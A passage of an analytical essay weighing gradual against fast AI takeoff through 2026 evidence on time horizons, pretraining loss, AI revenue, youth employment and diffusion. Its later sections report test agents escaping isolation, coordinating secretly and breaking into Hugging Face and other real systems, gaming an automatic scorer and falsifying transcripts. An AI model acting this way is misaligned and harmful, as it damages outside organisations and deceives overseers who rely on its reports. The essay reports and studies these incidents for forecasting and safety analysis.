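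METR's other main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

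Steady progress on this trend can produce an abrupt effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. It would complete a 100-hour project once in a thousand attempts with a ten-hour horizon, and 71 per cent of the time with a 200-hour horizon. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, that improvement would take less than 16 months. In that time, a company might go from having no use for the AI on such projects to depending on it.

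The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain. One plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

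However, equal doublings of the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An AI whose ability improved at a steady rate would have seemed to jump from the 3-minute horizon to the 30-minute one.

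Ability also varies with the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other work might not have sped up as much. If research depends on judgement, and judgement improves more slowly, then judgement could become the bottleneck that keeps ρ low.

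### A jump in the loss record

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

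These numbers look tiny, but they apply to every token, the small piece of text that a model predicts at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about 17 per cent. Over 100 tokens, this compounds, making the correct passage about 6 million times more probable. Nobody can infer from that factor what new things a model will be able to do. Yudkowsky commented that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

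Loss can also be a poor guide to ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, and it admits that it had little unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Anthropic has since published its own curve, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where loss also falls over time.

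After February 2026, the mismatch reversed. Loss broke sharply from its trend, but two broad indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain this, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. This is only a hypothesis so far, but the mismatch itself is evidence that a sudden improvement in something fundamental needn't cause an equally sudden improvement in what AI can do.

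The sudden fall in loss may not come from research feedback, either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats a backlog as the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research, along with a great deal of unused compute, within a few months. This resembles Christiano's example of people suddenly deciding to use AI in research, because in both cases something held back progress that could have come gradually, and it then arrived all at once.

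### Which view does fast, continuous progress support?

Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually. In 2021 he said that AI would at some point double the whole field's rate of progress, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all AI research sounded like something that would come only after the end of the world. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, long before it can do the whole job. This fits Christiano's account better than one in which AI contributes little until somebody finds the core of general reasoning.

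But if the doublings in Christiano's sequence take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, they add up to only a year. That is far too short for the slow doubling of world output that the four-year test requires, unless the economy was already booming. So progress could closely match his prediction about AI research, and his prediction about the economy could still be wrong.

Smooth curves are also weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he predicted a jump in AI's effect on the world and made no firm prediction about loss or test scores. He said in 2021 that some step in the process always looks continuous. The evidence from 2026 counts most against forecasters who thought a fast takeoff would need a brilliant new idea, because ordinary research feedback may be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the pace of progress changes at companies like Anthropic. If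 the pace doubles again within a year and training compute can't explain the change, it will be hard to argue that AI gave progress only a single boost. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, r is probably below one, or experiments are already limiting AI progress.

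## How closely has AI's economic effect followed its abilities?

Christiano's forecast is about the whole economy, which can stay the same even while AI speeds up research inside one company. He expects weaker systems to earn enormous sums and raise world output before the most powerful ones exist. The table compares AI's abilities since GPT-1 with revenue and investment. Revenue is the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised from 2024 by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve. Investment is the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

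| Year | What AI could do | Revenue | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 handled simple language tests after extra training on each one | almost none | about $70 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text on request | a few million dollars | about $95 billion |
| 2023 | Models solved 4.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench | about $1 billion | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | Models solved 71.7% of them | about $6 billion | about $240 billion |
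| 2025 | Models solved 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | about $30 billion | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | Models solved 94% of FrontierMath, and AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem | $100 billion by July | up to $740 billion planned |

The SWE-bench scores appear in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* The FrontierMath scores and the 2026 revenue appear in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The other sums are approximate and come from company statements and press reports.

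AI revenue at first lagged behind ability. GPT-3 could write fluent text in 2020, but sales did not reach $1 billion a year until 2023, after OpenAI had released a public chatbot. Sales then grew a hundredfold in about three years, or 4.6 times a year on average. In 2023, Christiano thought revenue from large general models was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not faster. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

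Forecasters made much bigger mistakes about AI's abilities than about its economic effect. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right.

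The $100 billion is about 0.08 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. AI started at a similar share, 0.1 per cent, in the earlier worked example of the four-year test. In that example, the test is met only if AI's output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year, and revenue has been growing faster than that. If revenue equalled AI's whole output and kept growing 4.6-fold a year, while everything else grew 3 per cent a year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin around the middle of 2030, before any four-year doubling had finished.

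This is only an illustration, since few industries keep growing this fast once they are large. Revenue is also a rough measure of output. It overstates AI's contribution when customers cancel other software to pay for it, and it leaves out other AI companies' sales and the benefit to people who use free versions. But the calculation shows how an economy could look ordinary in 2026 and still be on a path that fails Christiano's test.

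So far, investment is the easier effect to find in the output figures. The four firms plan to increase their investment by about $330 billion in 2026, almost 0.3 per cent of world output. This could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth this year if it doesn't displace other investment or merely push up prices. Some of the money pays for things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. More importantly, this growth comes from building data centres rather than from what the AI in them does. For this reason, Insee (2026), the French statistical office, separates AI's effect on demand from its effect on productivity. It also warns that a sharp market correction would hit American economic activity hard.

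### Output, productivity and jobs

According to the International Monetary Fund, world output has grown by a little over 3 per cent a year since 2023, about as fast as in the 2010s. For output to double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year.

Companies have adopted AI quickly without becoming much more productive. Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026) reports that by early 2026, more than two thirds of French companies with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI. Most of them used general-purpose tools for support work such as administration and sales, and productivity gains were still limited. Companies in knowledge-intensive sectors had gone further, with more specialised uses.

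By contrast, Insee reports that employment in computer programming began to fall in the past two years in both the United States and France, while the sector's value added has been rising. This implies that output per worker has gone up. AI's abilities have also improved most visibly in programming, so in this one sector its economic effect seems to have followed its abilities fairly closely.

Three studies of employment in 2026 reached different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

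The Stanford study used individual workers' monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The researchers sorted occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how many of their tasks AI could do or help with, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

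A 19 per cent gap can exist without visibly affecting total employment. If these young workers would otherwise hold 3 per cent of all jobs, for example, the shortfall is less than 0.6 per cent of employment, and other workers may have filled some of it.

The Stanford researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked, which makes two popular alternative explanations less likely. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

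*Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compares hiring in French occupations with different exposure to AI. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations have fallen too, and companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave, a company can hire fewer people without shrinking, which makes it harder to get a job there.

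Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Its researchers used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. They compared hiring and separation rates across jobs grouped by exposure to AI and by whether AI was more likely to help workers or replace them. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the jobs where AI could most easily replace workers. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group.

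The Canadian result is less reassuring than it appears, because jobs with little exposure to AI are a good comparison only if nothing else is affecting them. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. If those hit the less exposed jobs harder, they could hide an effect of AI. Other events can also look like an effect of AI. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had risen above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic.

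The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding jobs than those in less exposed ones, while separation rates have stayed about equal. That resembles the American pattern, although the bank measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US government household survey and found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

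AI may well be making it harder for beginners to enter some occupations. If so, the effect is still too small or too hard to separate from other events for economists to agree on its size, and it is far smaller than the upheaval gradualists expect before the most powerful AI arrives.

### Why effects can lag behind abilities

A new tool rarely fits the way people already work. A company that wants AI to handle insurance claims has to put its records in order, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and change their jobs. Until then, employees may gain little from AI beyond writing emails faster, much as factory owners at first gained little by attaching electric motors to their old shafts and belts.

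The changes cost money before they bring returns. Economists call them complementary investments, because they make the technology worth much more. Companies can't buy most of them ready-made, and national accounts treat much of the spending on training and reorganisation as a running cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall just as a useful technology begins to spread. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the Stanford researchers, and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph, which dips and later rises.

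Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. In the first year, 15 of them stop their usual work to redesign how the company operates around a new technology, and output falls to 85. In the second year, 10 are still working on the redesign, and the other 90 are 5 per cent more productive than before, so output is 94.5. In the third year, all 100 are back at their usual work and 20 per cent more productive than at the start, so output is 120. An economist who looked only at the first two years would conclude that the technology had made the company less productive, while one who looked only at the third would overrate the technology by missing the 25 person-years spent on the redesign.

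The J-curve predicts limited gains in the early years of AI, like those of French companies. But gains would also be limited if AI were not very useful for most companies' work, so the curve can't by itself support a forecast of a boom. To tell the two explanations apart, economists need to follow the companies that have already reorganised around AI and see whether they gain more than the rest.

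The Stanford researchers found that the kind of knowledge a job needs can also be an obstacle. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Language models learn mostly from text, so an AI might pass a profession's exams well before it can do the job. Part of this lag is a gap in ability that tests don't measure, and better AI could close that gap without any company reorganising.

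### Does diffusion set the speed limit?

The essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on slow diffusion. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from people deploying it, not from developers inventing it. If so, slow deployment limits AI's effects no matter how fast the methods improve.

As part of their evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these programs rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because nobody can anticipate everything a complex model will do in practice. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Regulators also delay adoption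 in medicine and other high-risk fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produced better data, which produced a better system. This took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, including in drug trials and economic policy.

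They also give little weight to rapid adoption. They cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but which estimated that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. According to Todd, people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. If tasks are a fair substitute for hours and people still got a quarter more done, AI would have raised productivity by about 1.4 per cent in total. Even if they got twice as much done, the total would be 5.7 per cent, spread over several years.

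The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot between patients. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The reply attributes the two decades spent on self-driving cars to how much data those systems needed, and argues that future systems may need far less, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

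The figures on doctors and lawyers are weaker support than they seem because they count how many people use AI, not how much more those people achieve with it. Two thirds of French companies also use AI. The evidence so far on the ordinary economy favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

In the more important part of its reply, the AI Futures Project says it thinks AI will have its decisive effects through AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so they can put a new model to work on research immediately. If that research produces superintelligence, the companies can use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the research stage will go so quickly. They accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research, but point out that a large increase in papers can leave a field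 stuck on its established ideas. The AI Futures Project agrees that the growth will be gradual but expects it to be very steep. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, supports that expectation.

Both arguments could be right, each about a different part of the economy. In that case AI would keep improving quickly inside a few companies while hospitals, factories and government offices took years to adopt it. World output would look normal until very late, then change abruptly if the companies' most advanced systems could get around the obstacles. Slow diffusion would then make the future look more like the one Yudkowsky describes, although Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as a reason for calm. Slow diffusion protects people from sudden change only if it also slows the most powerful systems, or if those systems can't do much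 without everyone else's cooperation.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes people who expect no takeoff at all. Some of them see AGI as the next innovation that keeps growth in the leading economies at 2 per cent for a while longer, or adds half a percentage point. Growth figures up to 2026 fit their view as well as Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, because nobody in the dispute expected AI to change world output much while it was still this small.

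### The revenue test

Because world output will change so late, Christiano proposed in 2023 watching an earlier signal, the revenue of large, general AI systems. On the gradualist view, this revenue will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive, so it must pass every smaller figure along the way. On the fast-takeoff view, it could stop growing at almost any level, because a far more powerful AI might arrive first.

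He represented the fast-takeoff view by spreading the probability of a takeoff evenly over the six tenfold steps in revenue from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. Each step completed without a takeoff removes a sixth of the fast-takeoff view's original probability and none of the gradualist view's. At $100 billion, four of the six steps are complete. Under the fast-takeoff view, the chance of getting that far without a takeoff was only one third, so the likelihood ratio is three to one in favour of gradualism.

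The answer depends on where the range starts and ends. The table gives the likelihood ratio for Christiano's range and two others.

| Revenue reached | $10 million to $10 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have now reached the $100 billion row. Someone who began with a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would lower it to about 14 per cent if the ratio is three, or 20 per cent if it is two. Anyone who already took the first $1 billion into account in 2023 would apply only the remaining factor of two. Further revenue growth would strengthen the evidence, since going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles the ratio in Christiano's version.

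Steven Byrnes argued that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about the sales of language models, because he does not regard them as early versions of general AI. He expects general AI to need a different kind of learning. By comparison, he said, the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and it would be wrong to treat the law as implicitly predicting every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe.

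Christiano answered that any claim about takeoff speed has implications for the economic impact of language models. If they transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff, whatever came afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think that language models won't transform the world first, and should give an upper limit on their impact. He allowed that someone who expects general AI very soon, for independent reasons, can say that weaker systems won't have time to earn much. This reply seems right, but it establishes only that the fast-takeoff view needs some upper limit on revenue, not that every amount below the limit is equally likely on that view.

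Byrnes used that gap in his second objection. Tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, and translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, so he thought it had always been obvious that AI short of general AI could earn at least $1 billion a year. The range in the middle column of the table therefore starts at $1 billion, which lowers the ratio at $100 billion from three to two.

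Byrnes then suggested that language models could become as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and level off there without leading to general AI. Christiano asked what would allow an impact of $1 trillion a year but rule out $10 trillion. Byrnes had no firm answer. He expected the models to level off once they could assist skilled people but mostly not replace them, and said he could be wrong.

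Revenue can't yet show whether Byrnes is right. If he expects language models to level off somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in annual revenue, he should have been sure they would reach $100 billion. Reaching that figure is therefore no evidence against his view, though it is evidence against the view that AI would remain a minor business until general AI arrived. Revenue will start to count against Byrnes only when it passes $1 trillion a year.

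The models' abilities are better evidence about Byrnes's view. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. That is hard to describe as assisting skilled people, although mathematics is unusual because computers can often check the answers, and a proof needs no customers, regulators or retrained staff. The Stanford researchers have so far found employment rising among experienced people whose work depends on tacit knowledge. If AI starts to replace them, Byrnes's limit will be hard to defend.

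## Can an AI system have large effects before it is released?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion applies mainly to products that customers have to adopt. Unreleased software can affect the world in other ways. If a developer tests it on a computer network, it may act on other people's machines. It may also make a discovery, such as a proof or a flaw in a widely used algorithm, that matters even if the system is never sold.

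Developers also test AI on a scale that was impossible with earlier machines. The Wright brothers had one aircraft in 1903, and it made four flights before a gust of wind wrecked it. An AI developer can start thousands of copies of an unreleased model in a day, and needs many runs to learn what the model can do.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000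 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, the day after an alarm about its own systems. It then quarantined the model and delayed some training runs.

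The agents gained nothing from the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right answers, according to OpenAI, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found them. Early aircraft had little impact partly because unreliable aircraft mostly stay on the ground, but an agent's unreliability can itself cause large effects if the agent has access to other people's computers.

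After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during exercises that their instructions described as simulations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

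Anthropic had to tell the victims. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

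The first three cases Anthropic found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a developer who made 100 runs would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an incident, while one who made 100,000 would have a 99 per cent chance. In reality the risk varied between runs, since four of the six came from the same exercise. Even so, very rare behaviour can still affect the world when developers test AI on this scale.

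Both companies had also switched off safeguards to measure their models' full abilities. They think the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked these actions. So an AI system can be more likely to cause this kind of harm before its release than after, which is the opposite of what happened with aircraft and electric motors.

### Discoveries that need no customers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain encryption methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

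Governments had already begun to respond. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Post-quantum standards are newer, rest on different mathematics, and are designed to withstand quantum computers. A cryptography researcher quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin,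 2026).

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work. If the report is correct, a government has restricted what companies may do with AI because of something that unreleased models found.

The size of the discovery is hard to judge while the algorithms remain secret. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly. The NSA also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, so it evidently doesn't regard all current encryption as broken. No secrets are known to have been stolen so far, but organizations have changed their plans. Anthropic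 and OpenAI, for example, had expected to need several more years to finish moving their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Slow diffusion mostly delays the defence here. One team can find a weakness in an algorithm in a few months, but every organisation that uses the algorithm then has to replace it. An American executive order from June 2026 gave government agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so an attack that becomes practical in 2030 could expose messages sent in 2026.

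The other discovery was in pure mathematics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

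The result had a large effect on mathematics, where specialists had worked on Navier–Stokes for decades and now have to absorb the answer. It has had little effect elsewhere. Engineers were already using approximate solutions to design aircraft, and they don't need a general theorem to continue. The institute's rules also delay the prize by requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. An unreleased system can therefore produce a result that experts regard as historic without noticeably changing the economy.

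### Were these early prototypes?

These cases show that AI can matter before it reaches customers. Unreleased models led to police reports, classified briefings and changes to security plans at some of the world's largest companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the break-ins also led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. Anyone who waits for AI to show up in productivity figures will miss early effects like these.

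An unreleased system is not necessarily an early one. OpenAI calls the model behind most of the July attack a "research model prototype", which in ordinary engineering language means an experimental version, not the first system of a new kind. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models in the same tests, and Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Both came from an industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In Christiano's analogy, they resemble a new airliner on a test flight more than the Wright Flyer. A new airliner can do a lot of damage on a test flight, but that would not show that the first aircraft were powerful.

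The damage was also limited. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put OpenAI's costs in the millions. Even $100 million would be a thousandth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. None of the documented break-ins destroyed a company or shut down a public service.

It is less clear that future incidents will also be limited. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Those abilities are growing quickly. If METR is right, the small scale of the damage in 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if much more capable models behaved the same way.

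Gradualists can also point out that weaker systems gave warning, because the public announcements in cryptography became steadily more serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an earlier model had found better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, which also had no practical consequences yet. The weaknesses in algorithms that people use became public days later. This looks like the sequence Christiano would expect, but the companies are keeping the dates of the discoveries secret, so the models may have made them in a different order.

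The warnings before the Hugging Face attack are better documented. One agent left a message for others on 12 May, and by late May an OpenAI team had seen agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The break-in at Hugging Face came about 60 days after the first message.

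Similarly, Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but its tests before release did not reveal anything this severe. It first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, and concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned only after a longer investigation. When it recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. So this behaviour doesn't simply get worse as models improve, and is therefore harder to predict from a trend in ability.

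METR's findings offer some evidence about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it is sure it can hide everything. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, even though they could hide only a little of their activity, and investigators caught them. A gradualist would predict this sort of early, clumsy attempt. But these agents were trying to fool a test scorer, and an AI with a long-term plan would have much more reason to wait. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

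### What a gap between internal and public models would hide

Forecasters who rely on public evidence can also miss abilities that developers have not released. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Developers can also withhold some of a model's abilities from the public when they release it. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

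Such a gap hides more capability when progress is faster. The table shows how many times longer an internal model's time horizon would be than a public model's if the public models were older versions of the internal ones.

| Public models' delay | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
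| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At the pace of growth METR reported in November, a developer that releases models after a six-month delay would have an internal model with a time horizon of about 86 hours when its public model has one of 27 hours.

A constant delay does little harm to forecasts, because the public trend is late but has the right slope. A growing delay is more misleading, because it makes progress look slower than it is. If internal horizons double every 3.6 months and the delay grows by three months each year, the public sees only nine months of progress a year, and the public doubling time is 4.8 months. If a company then released everything once the delay reached a year, the public horizon would jump tenfold at once, even though progress inside the company had been smooth.

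The gap also weakens the revenue test. A company might keep its best model for its own research because the model is unsafe to sell or because faster research is worth more than sales. Revenue could then level off, as Byrnes expects, even though language models were still improving.

Competition limits how long a company can keep its best models internal. Customers will go to a rival that sells a better model, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the July attack. A wide gap between internal and released models would last only if one company were far ahead, or if the leading companies all held back, perhaps because governments told them to. The internal models in the July and August reports don't seem to have been far ahead of models the companies had already named, so the gap may have been small then and grown since.

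Outsiders could correct for the gap if companies regularly published what their internal models can do. Those reports would still leave out effects the companies don't know about, such as the January break-in that Anthropic took seven months to find.

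## Which predictions could test the two views, and how have they turned out?

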